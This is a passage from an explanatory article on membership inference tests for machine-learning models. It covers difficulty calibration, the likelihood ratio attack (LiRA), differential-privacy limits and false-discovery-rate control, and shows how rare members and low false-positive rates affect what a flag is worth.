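The items above the threshold τ before rescaling are the same items that are above g(τ) afterwards. The available pairs of TPR and FPR therefore stay the same, and so does the ROC curve. Moving the threshold only picks a different point on that curve. The biostatistics text *Continuous diagnostic tests* explains that the curve depends on how the scores rank the cases, not on the scores' values.

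Medical statisticians routinely use this fact. *Systematic Evaluation of Candidate Blood Markers for Detecting Ovarian Cancer* describes putting different markers on a common scale by subtracting the healthy women's average and dividing by their standard deviation. For each marker, the same formula rescales every woman's reading, so the ROC curve doesn't change. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016) apply the same reasoning to probability calibration in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*. They show with a counterexample that a classifier with any AUROC between 0.5 and 1 can have perfectly calibrated probabilities, even though some researchers had believed that making the probabilities accurate required giving up some ability to separate sick from healthy patients.

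Difficulty calibration subtracts a different amount from each item. Write b(x) for the reference models' average score on x. If item a has a higher raw score than item c, the correction swaps them when

b(a) − b(c) > s(a) − s(c).

In the example above, the reference averages differ by 1.44 and the raw scores by 0.35, so the two items swap places in the ranking. The AUROC rises with each pair of a member and a non-member that the correction moves into the right order, and falls with each pair it wrongly reverses. Reordering also allows combinations of TPR and FPR that no threshold on the raw scores could reach.

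Difficulty calibration helps when a detector compares different items. If a tester had one photograph and a hundred models, and wanted to know which models had trained on it, the photograph's difficulty would be the same in every comparison, so subtracting it would change nothing. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proves a version of this in a simplified statistical model, where the best test for any single item, given enough data, is a threshold on its raw loss. But the right threshold differs from item to item, so a detector that ranks thousands of items against each other needs a common scale.

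Some categories of picture, such as the many dog breeds in the larger ImageNet collection, are harder to tell apart than others, so Carlini and colleagues tested a coarser correction that subtracts a single amount for each category. It raised the AUROC by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, but it did not improve accuracy or the TPR at low FPRs. One likely reason is that it leaves the order within each category unchanged, so an easy picture of an aeroplane that the model never saw still ranks above a hard one from the training set.

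### Better ranking, lower accuracy

Watson and colleagues tested their method on seven datasets of images and personal records. They trained each target model on half of a private set of items and kept the other half as non-members, so the prevalence of members was 50%. They used a separate public set to train the reference models, usually one, and to choose the threshold. For most datasets they repeated this five times with new random splits.

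On CIFAR-10, calibrating the loss raised the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.731 but lowered accuracy from 0.712 to 0.657. The improvement was at low false-positive rates, where the raw loss did about as well as guessing and the calibrated loss identified a group of members with few false alarms.

The gap test, a cruder detector that Watson and colleagues also analysed, makes the reason for the lower accuracy easiest to see. It flags an item whenever the target model classifies it correctly, so its TPR is the model's accuracy on its training items and its FPR is the model's accuracy on new items. For the paper's CIFAR-10 models, these accuracies average 94.6% and 74.0%. The calibrated gap test flags an item only if the target model classifies it correctly and the reference model does not.

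The reference model trained on neither group, so it gets 74% of each right. On non-members, the two models are equally accurate but make some different mistakes. Watson and colleagues found that the target model alone got 8% to 12% of non-members right, and all of these become false positives. The share of members that only the target model gets right is 20.6%, the difference between its accuracy on members and on non-members, plus up to 2% to correct for members that only the reference model gets right. The figures below assume 10% for non-members and a 1% correction.

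| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap test | 94.6% | 74.0% | 60.3% | 1.3 |
| Calibrated gap test | 21.6% | 10.0% | 55.8% | 2.2 |

The calibrated test misses most members, and accuracy on a balanced sample counts a missed member as much as a false alarm. But each flag from the calibrated test is stronger evidence of membership, which matters more when members are rare.

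Calibration improved some results and worsened others. With one reference model, it raised the AUROC of the loss test from 0.542 to 0.648 on a set of German credit records but lowered it from 0.911 to 0.903 on CIFAR-100. Using ten reference models raised the AUROC to 0.914 on CIFAR-100 and 0.739 on CIFAR-10. Watson and colleagues also calibrated a score based on how strongly an item would change the model's parameters in further training. Calibration raised that score's AUROC from 0.678 to 0.787 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.540 to 0.511 on ImageNet.

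How well calibration works depends on the score it starts from. The worst result came from a score that uses the model's confidence in its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On CIFAR-100, calibration lowered its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.707. A reference model can be confidently wrong about a member that the target model gets confidently right. Both scores are then high, so subtracting one from the other removes the evidence of membership.

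### The likelihood ratio attack

Subtracting an average ignores how much an item's score varies between models. A calibrated score of 1 is strong evidence if the item's score rarely varies by more than 0.2, and weak evidence if it often varies by 1 or 2. Subtracting an average also ignores how much training on the item usually changes its score. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses for individual photographs. Some had a high loss when the model had not trained on them and a very low loss when it had. Others were hard to fit even for models that had trained on them.

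Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) takes both into account. Privacy researchers call these tests attacks because someone could use them to expose whose data a model was trained on.

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of the available data, so that every item is in the training set of about half of them.
2. For the item being tested, take the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct label and convert it to a logit, φ(p) = log(p/(1−p)).
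3. Fit one bell curve to the logits of the models that trained on the item, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. Fit another to the logits of the models that did not, with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out.
4. Calculate the target model's logit for the item, and read off the height of each curve at that value.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve by the height of the "out" curve. If the ratio is above the threshold, flag the item.

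In symbols, the score is

Λ(x) = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²),

where φ is the target model's logit and N is the height of the bell curve. The same reference models can serve for every item, because each of them trained on half of the items and not on the rest.

The test uses logits because Carlini and colleagues found that they roughly follow a bell curve, whereas probabilities crowd near 0 and 1 and losses have a long tail on one side. Fitting a curve also lets the tester estimate how unusual an extreme value is without having observed one. An earlier, similar test by Jiayuan Ye and colleagues instead counts how many reference models have a loss as low as the target model's, so with 256 reference models it can't achieve an FPR below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

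The next table applies LiRA to the two items from the earlier example, with invented means and standard deviations.

| | Easy non-member | Hard member |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's logit | 2.97 | 0.71 |
| Models that trained on the item, mean (standard deviation) | 3.00 (0.50) | 0.90 (0.60) |
| Models that did not, mean (standard deviation) | 2.78 (0.50) | −1.25 (0.80) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.07 | 25.5 |
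| Chance of a logit this high for a non-member | 35% | 0.7% |

For the easy item, the two curves almost coincide, so the evidence hardly changes the odds, while for the hard item the evidence multiplies the odds by about 25. Prenatal laboratories do the same calculation when they turn a multiple of the median into a likelihood ratio, but they use one pair of curves for everyone. LiRA estimates a pair for each item.

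The full procedure, which Carlini and colleagues call the online version, needs reference models that trained on the item. A tester who receives a new item therefore has to train new models. The offline version uses only models that did not train on it. It fits the "out" curve alone and calculates the share of that curve lying below the target model's logit:

Λ_offline(x) = Φ((φ − μ_out)/σ_out),

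where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a one-sided test of whether the target model does surprisingly well for a model that never saw the item. The last row of the table gives the complement, the chance that such a model would do at least as well. The z-score in prenatal DNA testing has the same form. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation in ROC* describes a more general medical counterpart, which places a patient's marker within the distribution for healthy people who share characteristics such as age.

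The offline version tests whether a result is unusual for a non-member, but not whether it is typical of a member. This makes it somewhat weaker, though the difference on CIFAR-10 was small. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version caught 7.1% of members and the online version caught 8.4%.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The reason for using a ratio is a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). It applies to a choice between two hypotheses that each specify how likely every possible observation is. In that case, no test with the same significance level is more powerful than the likelihood-ratio test (*Neyman-Pearson lemma*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). For a leak detector, the significance level is the FPR and the power is the TPR, so no other test that uses the same observations can catch more members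 at the same FPR.

For the proof, suppose the tester must decide which observations to flag. Flagging an observation raises the FPR by its probability for non-members and the TPR by its probability for members. If the FPR has a fixed limit, the tester should flag observations in order of true positives gained per false positive, from highest to lowest, until the FPR reaches that limit. True positives per false positive is the likelihood ratio, so the tester flags the observations whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold.

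Membership inference compares two hypotheses, that the target model came from a training run that included the item and that it came from one that did not. The ideal ratio would compare how likely each kind of run is to produce the model's exact parameters. Nobody can calculate that, so Carlini and colleagues use the model's output on the item, which discards any other traces the item left in the model. LiRA also has to estimate its curves from a limited number of models, and it assumes that the curves are bell-shaped. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* points out that the test may no longer be the best one if they are not. So the lemma explains why LiRA uses a ratio, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimated ratio beats every alternative.

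Researchers disagree about whether LiRA corrects fully for difficulty. In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) object that it applies one threshold to every item's ratio and so leaves some differences between items uncorrected. One threshold would be right if the ratios were exact and every item were equally likely to be a member. The lemma would then apply to the item and its logit together, so no other rule could catch more members overall for the same total number of false positives. (An item with a higher prior probability of membership would need a smaller ratio, just as an older mother needs weaker evidence to screen positive for Down syndrome.) But estimated ratios have errors, and some items may have ratios that are too high whether or not the model trained on them.

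A second comparison can reduce these errors. RMIA, a method by Sajjad Zarifzadeh and colleagues, measures how often an item's ratio exceeds those of randomly chosen other items by a set margin. Niu and colleagues combine this kind of comparison with LiRA's bell curves and also account for the size of each difference. They report that this raised the TPR at low FPRs by more than 25% over strong existing methods.

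### The original results

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA and earlier tests on the same models, using 256 reference models for each of the smaller datasets. They repeated each attack ten times. For every test, they chose the threshold with the highest TPR at a given FPR, which requires knowing which items are members. The CIFAR-10 results follow.

| Test | Correction for each item | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR | Balanced accuracy |
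|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Watson and colleagues | Average loss without the item | 1.3% | 0.1% | 59.1% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | Midpoint of average losses with and without the item | 1.7% | 0.1% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | Bell curves with and without the item | 8.4% | 2.2% | 63.8% |

The loss test was more accurate than both of the simpler calibrated tests, although it found no members at either FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, guessing would catch 0.1% of members. The score from Watson and colleagues caught 13 times as many, and LiRA caught 84 times as many. LiRA's likelihood ratio is therefore 84, higher than the 55 of the Swedish mammography screening. But the screening caught 80.5% of cancers, and LiRA misses more than nine members in ten at this threshold.

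At the stricter threshold, LiRA's likelihood ratio is about 2,200, but this figure is less certain because the threshold depends on very few false positives. Each attack had about 25,000 non-member photographs, so a false-positive rate of 0.001% means an average of 0.25 false positives per attack, or two or three over ten attacks.

LiRA's advantage also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-100, it caught 27.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 5.4% for the score from Watson and colleagues. For a small language model trained on sentences from WikiText-103, the two figures were 1.4% and 1.1%.

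Carlini and colleagues then added LiRA's components one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows the TPR on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%.

| | No item-specific correction | Offline version | Online version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Logits instead of losses | 0.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Bell curves | – | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Several copies of each photograph | 0.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

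The copies are mirrored or slightly shifted versions of the photograph, like those used to train the target model. A single mirrored copy gave most of the benefit.

Without an item-specific correction, using logits instead of losses barely changed the loss test's TPR. In theory, the TPR should not have changed at all, because a logit rises whenever the loss falls, so both rank items in the same order. The small difference may come from rounding, because a computer can store many near-certain predictions as the same number, and Carlini and colleagues calculate logits more precisely in such cases.

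With a correction for each item, the same change more than tripled the TPR of the offline version, so the choice of scale can matter about as much as the decision to make a correction. The scale matters because the correction subtracts one score from another, and an increasing function preserves the order of scores but not the distances between them. Suppose the reference models give one photograph's correct label a probability of 99% and the target model gives it 99.9%. The loss falls by only 0.009, but the logit rises by 2.3. For another photograph, the probability rises from 50% to 60%, which lowers the loss by 0.18 and raises the logit by 0.4. Calibrated losses therefore rank the second photograph higher, and calibrated logits reverse the order.

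LiRA detects some kinds of member much more easily than others. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 photographs with random, mostly wrong labels to a CIFAR-10 training set. The "in" and "out" curves were much further apart for these than for ordinary photographs, because a model will not give a wrong label a high probability unless it has memorised the photograph with that label. Photographs from a different source, with correct labels, were only slightly easier to detect than ordinary ones. Watson and colleagues found that many of the members their own method identified most confidently were atypical of their category but not extreme outliers. The members caught by a test that catches 8.4% of them are therefore not a random sample, and the test may be much worse at detecting a leak of ordinary items.

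The experiments also favoured the tester in some ways. Half of the items were members, and the reference models drew their training data from the same collection as the target model. LiRA did equally well when the reference models were trained on a separate collection of similar photographs, but photographs from a different source lowered its TPR at low FPRs. They also raised its AUROC, which Carlini and colleagues could not explain. Using reference models with a different design from the target model mattered less. In an attack on one publicly available classifier, it reduced the TPR from 5% to 4%.

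### Estimating difficulty with fewer models

Training one CIFAR-10 classifier took about six minutes, so training 256 took about 26 hours. This approach is impractical for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. LiRA also gets worse quickly with fewer than 64 reference models, because a standard deviation estimated from a few values is unreliable. Carlini and colleagues found that in this case it is better to estimate the means separately for each item but use one standard deviation for all items. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites evidence that LiRA is close to guessing with two reference models, while RMIA can match its performance with one to four.

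Even one reference model is useful for some language models. *Leaky Students* (2026) varied the number of reference models from one to eight in tests on 15 models that had learned from a larger model's feedback. With one reference model, the AUROC ranged from 0.612 to 0.910. The AUROC was higher with eight than with four in every case. The TPR at an FPR of 1% was also higher with eight than with one, but adding a reference model sometimes lowered it.

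*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses no reference models. It relies on the target model's scores for similar photographs that the model did not train on, instead of other models' scores for the photograph itself. These neighbours either come from a held-out set or are variations made by an image generator. Their logits replace those of the reference models in the offline version of LiRA.

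The neighbours must be similar to the photograph but not too similar. If the target model has memorised a photograph, it will also do unusually well on a near-copy. The neighbours' scores will then be too high, and the member will look normal. If the neighbours are too different, they measure the difficulty of some other picture. A developer can reduce this problem by scoring the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, before it memorised much, but outsiders rarely have such a copy.

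Rita and colleagues tested this on 64 models for each dataset and training method, using 500 test photographs that were in the training data of half the models. The method did much better than an existing test that uses a single model, and closed much of the gap to tests with reference models. Two features of the experiment make the results look better than they otherwise would. The test photographs had deliberately wrong labels, which makes memorisation easier to detect, and for the generated neighbours, Rita and colleagues report the best result over several settings of the image generator.

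An earlier version of the same model can also provide the reference score. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this to image generators that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller collection of images. One of its methods compares the loss on an image before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the fine-tuning images almost perfectly. This method requires access to the earlier version, and it can't show whether an image was already in the original training data. The paper's other method needs no second model. It compares the generator's performance on the same image at different levels of added noise, and its TPR at an FPR of 1% was often double that of the best earlier tests that use the same information.

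## What the calibrated score is worth when leaks are rare

Half of the photographs in the original LiRA experiments were members, so the prior odds were even and a modest likelihood ratio was enough to make most flags correct. A list of real records will rarely contain such a high share of members. The table below applies the PPV formula to the CIFAR-10 rates that Carlini and colleagues published for LiRA and for the simpler calibrated score from Watson and colleagues.

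| Prevalence of members | Simpler score at 0.1% FPR (ratio 13) | LiRA at 0.1% FPR (ratio 84) | LiRA at 0.001% FPR (ratio 2,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 98.8% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 59% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 12% | 46% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.8% | 18% |

The uncalibrated loss test found no members at either FPR, so calibration clearly improves the result. But when members are rare, each tenfold drop in prevalence cuts the prior odds about tenfold, so the tester needs a likelihood ratio about ten times higher to keep the same PPV. A ratio of 84 gives a PPV of 50% when 1 item in 85 is a member, and a ratio of 2,200 gives the same PPV when about 1 in 2,200 is.

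The higher ratio comes from a stricter threshold, which misses more members. Suppose 1,000 of a million records are members. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA would find 84 members and raise 999 false alarms. At 0.001%, it would find 22 members and raise 10 false alarms. If only 100 of the million records were members, the stricter threshold would find about two of them and still raise 10 false alarms.

The realistic prevalence depends on how the tester drew up the list. A developer auditing its own model can choose any mix of members and non-members. An outsider who wants to know whether a hospital trained a model on a particular patient's record has to start from the share of such patients whose records the hospital used. Other evidence, such as a contract to supply data, can raise that starting point. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic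 Assumptions*, argue that members are usually a small part of a larger population, especially where the data are sensitive.

Bargav Jayaraman and colleagues raised the same problem in 2021 and proposed calculating precision at a realistic prevalence. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* adopts their measure and requires a PPV of at least 95% when 10% of items are members, because people can plausibly deny a less certain finding. Meeting this standard takes a likelihood ratio of at least 171. By the figures above, LiRA meets it at an FPR of 0.001% but not at 0.1%. The review sets four other conditions that an attack must meet to be a real threat to privacy, such as requiring a practical amount of computation. None of the attacks it examined met all five.

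### Setting the threshold without the answers

Carlini and colleagues picked each threshold knowing which photographs were members. An outsider does not know this and has to estimate the threshold from reference models. To measure how much this matters, Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models on random halves of 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and treated each in turn as the target. They found the threshold that would give the desired false positive rate for each of the other 255 models and applied the median of these thresholds to the target.

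They repeated this with three ways of training. The first copied the original LiRA experiments and produced very overconfident models, whose average loss on new photographs was 71 times their loss on the training photographs. The second added standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images and a stronger penalty on large parameters. This cut the loss ratio to 1.9 and raised accuracy on new photographs from 93.6% to 94.1%. The third also used transfer learning, in which models train on a larger image collection before training on CIFAR-10. These models, which also had a different design, had a loss ratio of 1.4 and an accuracy of 97.0%.

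The table gives the results for the online version of LiRA. The nominal FPR is the rate the tester aimed for.

| Training | Nominal FPR | Achieved TPR | Achieved FPR | PPV at π = 50% | PPV at π = 10% | PPV at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001% | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Against overfitting | 0.001% | 0.22% | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| With transfer learning | 0.001% | 0.08% | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
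| Original | 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.101% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Against overfitting | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.189% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| With transfer learning | 0.1% | 0.56% | 0.112% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

With the original training, thresholds set on one model worked well on others, and the PPVs were close to those calculated from the published rates. When the models were trained to reduce overfitting, LiRA found far fewer members, and a nominal FPR of 0.001% became an actual FPR of 0.033% on average. Members and non-members now had similar scores, so small differences between models changed the correct threshold a lot.

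The PPVs at the stricter threshold also make flags look more reliable than they are. Jebreel and Sánchez calculated a PPV for each target model and then averaged the 256 results. A target with no false positives among its 25,000 non-members counts as 100%, whatever the prevalence. For a collection of German traffic signs, with transfer learning, the average TPR was 0.038% and the average FPR was 0.037%, so a flag was almost no evidence of membership. Yet the average PPV at a prevalence of 1% was 26%.

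Pooling the flags from all 256 CIFAR-10 models trained against overfitting would give a PPV of about 43% at a prevalence of 10% and about 6% at 1%, compared with average PPVs of 91% and 67%. A few models, perhaps only one, account for much of the gap. The standard deviation of the achieved FPR was 14 times its mean, roughly as if one model had an FPR of 7.5% and the rest were near 0.004%. The average PPV describes a typical model better, but an outsider can't tell whether the model under test is typical.

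Part of the problem was that LiRA estimated a separate standard deviation for each photograph. When it used a single standard deviation for all photographs, the achieved FPR stayed at 0.002% and the average PPV rose to 97% at a prevalence of 10% and to 80% at 1%. Estimating more quantities for each item helps only if the estimates are stable, and the separate standard deviations apparently were not.

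Transfer learning left little for any version to detect. At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the online version's likelihood ratio was about 5. The offline version, which needs no models trained on the item, averaged a TPR of 0.126% and an FPR of 0.135%, no better than guessing.

Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that the models most exposed to LiRA are the least fit for use in sensitive settings, because the overconfidence that exposes them is also a sign of poor training. Across 41 configurations, the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracked LiRA's success, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. The ratio therefore gives developers an easily computed warning sign. But the experiments covered only small images and shopping records, and they acknowledge that scarce or unbalanced training data could make models vulnerable again. A model with a low average loss ratio can also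 still have a few badly exposed records.

They also tested whether repeated audits would pick out the same items. For each audit, they trained 256 new models and listed the photographs that LiRA correctly flagged for at least one model, at a nominal FPR of 0.001%. When two audits differed only in their random seeds, about half of the photographs on either list were on both. Over 12 such audits, 4,833 photographs appeared on at least one list, and only 367 of them (7.6%) appeared on all 12. At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, 15.2% of the listed photographs appeared on all 12.

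The full ranking was more stable than the top 1% lists, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between scores from different audits across all photographs. Most of the photographs that dropped out of the top 1% in another audit fell only a little below it. A flag that other audits don't repeat may still be right for a particular model already released, since each new model may memorise different photographs. But a developer can't use one audit to find the few records that need protection and assume that the others will be safe after retraining.

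### Verifying a very low false-positive rate

A tester who claims an FPR of 0.001% has to show it, and this takes a great many non-members. Suppose a detector wrongly flags none of n independent non-members. If its true FPR is f, the chance of this happening is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nf),

which falls to 5% when nf is about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 3/n. With 1,000 non-members the limit is 0.3%. Certifying 0.001% takes about 300,000 non-members without a single error, five times as many photographs as CIFAR-10 contains.

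A single attack on CIFAR-10 involves about 25,000 non-members, so one false positive gives an FPR of 0.004%. A threshold that keeps the measured FPR within 0.001% must therefore produce no false positives. This is why Jebreel and Sánchez obtained a PPV of exactly 100% at every prevalence when they set thresholds using the target model's own members and non-members.

If the tester puts the threshold just above the highest score among those 25,000 non-members, a new non-member from the same source still has a 1 in 25,001 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the expected FPR is 0.004%. By the 3/n rule, it could be as high as 0.012%. The next table shows what the published TPR of 2.2% would be worth in each case.

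| FPR | Likelihood ratio | PPV at π = 0.1% | PPV at π = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, as stated | 2,200 | 69% | 18% |
| 0.004%, expected for a new non-member | 550 | 36% | 5% |
| 0.012%, upper limit after no errors | 183 | 15% | 1.8% |

Carlini and colleagues repeated their attacks ten times, which narrows this range. But the repeats reused many of the same photographs, so they narrow it less than ten times as many separate non-members would.

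Smaller evaluations can't measure low FPRs. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes tests from a genomics challenge run by NIST, the US standards agency. Its analysis of low FPRs covers one participant's data, with 13 members and 103 non-members. A single false positive gives an FPR of 0.97%, so that is the lowest possible rate above zero. The TPR moves in steps of 7.7 percentage points, and a reported TPR of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as 21%.

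The same shortage of data weakens the evidence from a test that finds no leaks. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) responded to draft European guidelines that ask organisations to test whether supposedly anonymous data can reveal individuals. They argue that such a test needs a stated detection limit, as a laboratory test for a chemical does. In their example, a detector with an FPR of 0.1% checks 1,000 training records. One flag is likely by chance, and only four or more would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

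The number of exposed records needed to reliably produce four flags depends on the detector's TPR for such records. If it flagged every one, about 7 exposed records in 1,000 would give a 95% chance of detection. With a TPR of 50% it would take about 13, and with a TPR of 10%, about 68. LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 was 8.4% at this FPR, so an audit like this could easily find nothing unusual even if dozens of records were exposed.

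These figures assume the tester knows the FPR exactly. If the tester has to estimate it from another 1,000 records, and one of those is a false positive, the tester needs seven flags instead of four. Brännvall and colleagues suggest checking the TPR by inserting test records into the training data. If the detector can't find the inserted records, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that they didn't leak. Even if it finds them, the tester still has to assume that real records leak in the same way.

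### The ceiling set by differential privacy

A developer can limit the likelihood ratio before anyone attacks the model by training it with differential privacy. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. A smaller ε means stronger protection and usually a less accurate model.

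The limit on leak detectors follows in a few steps. Choose an item and any test, and let S be the set of all trained models for which the test would flag that item. The TPR for the item is the probability that training with it produces a model in S. The FPR is the probability that training without it does. The two training sets differ by one record, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR.

If all items are equally likely to be members, the inequality also holds for the average rates. The likelihood ratio is then at most e^ε, and

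PPV ≤ π·e^ε / (π·e^ε + 1 − π).

The derivation does not depend on how the test calculates its score, so the ceiling holds for the raw loss, for LiRA and for any better future calibration method.

| ε | Highest possible likelihood ratio | PPV ceiling at π = 10% | At π = 1% | At π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 60% | 13% |
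| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

At ε = 1, if 1% of candidates are members, at least 97 flags in 100 must be false. This protects the people in the training data, because almost anyone flagged can credibly say that the test is wrong. The protection is weaker when members are common. If half of the candidates are members, up to 73% of flags can be correct at the same ε.

The inequality also works in reverse. If a tester reliably measures a likelihood ratio of 84, the training can't have been ε-private for any ε below 4.4, the natural logarithm of 84. Auditors reason this way to check whether a developer implemented the privacy method correctly.

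Two details weaken the ceiling in practice. The usual training method gives a slightly looser guarantee,

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.001%. At an FPR of 0.1% this makes almost no difference. At an FPR of 0.001% it adds 1 to the highest possible ratio, raising it from 2.7 to 3.7 at ε = 1. A test with no false positives at all would face no ceiling on its PPV, though it could find at most a share δ of the members.

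The ceiling also depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single records and a person contributed five, the limit on the ratio for that person becomes e^(5ε). At ε = 1 and a prevalence of 1%, this raises the ceiling from 2.7% to 60%. The same applies to a text that appears five times in the training data.

A small ε can also reduce accuracy too much to be practical. Brännvall and colleagues note that developers of large models often choose a looser limit for this reason, and that actual leakage may be well below that limit. The genomics challenge included models trained with ε = 200, for which the theoretical ceiling is meaningless. Even so, LiRA found none of the 13 members at an FPR of up to 1%, although with so few members this is weak evidence of safety.

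### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The PPV calculations so far need the prevalence, which the tester usually has to guess. A method Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 avoids the guess by adjusting the threshold to the scores on the list. It controls the false-discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false flags among all flags, where the share counts as zero if there are no flags.

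The tester first needs a set of calibration items that are known to be non-members. The method then has three steps.

1. Give each candidate a p-value, which estimates how often a non-member would score at least as high. With n calibration items, it is (1 + the number of them that score at least as high) / (n + 1).
2. Sort the T candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·q/T, where q is the FDR the tester will accept. Flag the first k candidates.

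If the tester flags every candidate with a p-value up to t, they should expect at most about T·t false flags. With k flags in total, the estimated false share is T·t/k, which the third step keeps at or below q. For 1,000 candidates and q = 5%, a single candidate that stands out needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, but 20 strong candidates can all pass with p-values up to 0.001. The threshold is therefore stricter when members are rare, because fewer candidates score highly.

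Zhao, Qian and colleagues apply this to leak detectors in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. Their method can be added to an existing test, such as LiRA or a difficulty-calibrated loss. They prove that the FDR stays at or below q times the share of non-members among the candidates. The proof assumes that the calibration items are exchangeable with the non-members among the candidates, which roughly means that both come from the same source. For large language models, non-members from the same source are often hard to find.

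Zhao and colleagues' experiments do not show how the method performs when members are rare. The published FDR results are for lists in which 50% or 75% of items were members. In one test with LiRA on CIFAR-10, half the items were members and the target FDR was 15%. The measured FDR was 14.5%, which is within the target but above the theorem's tighter limit of 7.5%, so one of the theorem's assumptions may not have held exactly. They also tried lists with one member for every ten non-members, but for these they report the AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence.

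The method can't add to the evidence in the score. At a prevalence of 0.1%, keeping the FDR to 5% requires a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, more than eight times LiRA's 2,200, so a tester who applied the method with LiRA would usually flag nothing.

The number of calibration items sets a separate limit. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the method can flag k items only if

k ≥ T / (q·(n + 1)).

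With 100,000 candidates, 25,000 calibration items and q = 5%, at least 80 candidates would have to outscore every calibration item before the method could flag any. If 100 of the candidates were members, the detector would have to detect most of them at an FPR of about 0.004%.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model under conditions that strongly favoured the tester. The researchers repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters. They inserted one document from each matched pair, chosen by coin flip, and used the other as a non-member. The reference model was the original version, which had gone through the same training without the inserted documents, and no real outsider would have a reference that close.

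Subtracting the reference model's score gave an AUROC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the flagged documents, 79% would be members if half the candidates were members, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were. Dividing each document's calibrated score by an estimate of its random error raised the share of members caught to 8.8%. Banaei and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method with q = 5% to the documents that the model had seen once.

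| Prevalence of members | Members flagged with the calibrated score | Members flagged after dividing by its error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 54 of 4,832 |
| 20% | 0 | about 2 |
| 5% or less | 0 | almost none |

Along with the 54 members, the method flagged about three non-members, close to the accepted rate of false flags. The lists were short partly because of the number of calibration items, 3,865. When half the candidates were members, at least ten of them had to outscore every calibration item before the method could flag any.

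An empty list is the correct response to weak evidence, but it also lowers the FDR, which is an average over many uses of the method and counts each empty list as zero. If none of the tested items are members, every flag is false, so the method can meet a 5% target only by flagging nothing at least 95% of the time. When members are very rare, the few flags it produces can therefore be wrong much more than 5% of the time, even though the method meets its target.

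Banaei and colleagues recovered some of the lost members by running the same procedure separately for each group of documents, such as research papers, encyclopedia pages and question-and-answer posts, using calibration items from the same group. This raised the number of members flagged from 54 to 1,265 at a prevalence of 50%, and from about 2 to 170 at 20%. At 5%, the separate procedure flagged five members. The single threshold had been too strict for most groups because non-member research papers scored unusually high, even after the reference model corrected for each document's difficulty.

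## Which false positives calibration removes and which it adds

Calibration can leave some non-members with high scores, as it did with those research papers. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that subtracting reference scores also creates new false positives among hard items, while removing others among easy items.

### Hard non-members with high scores

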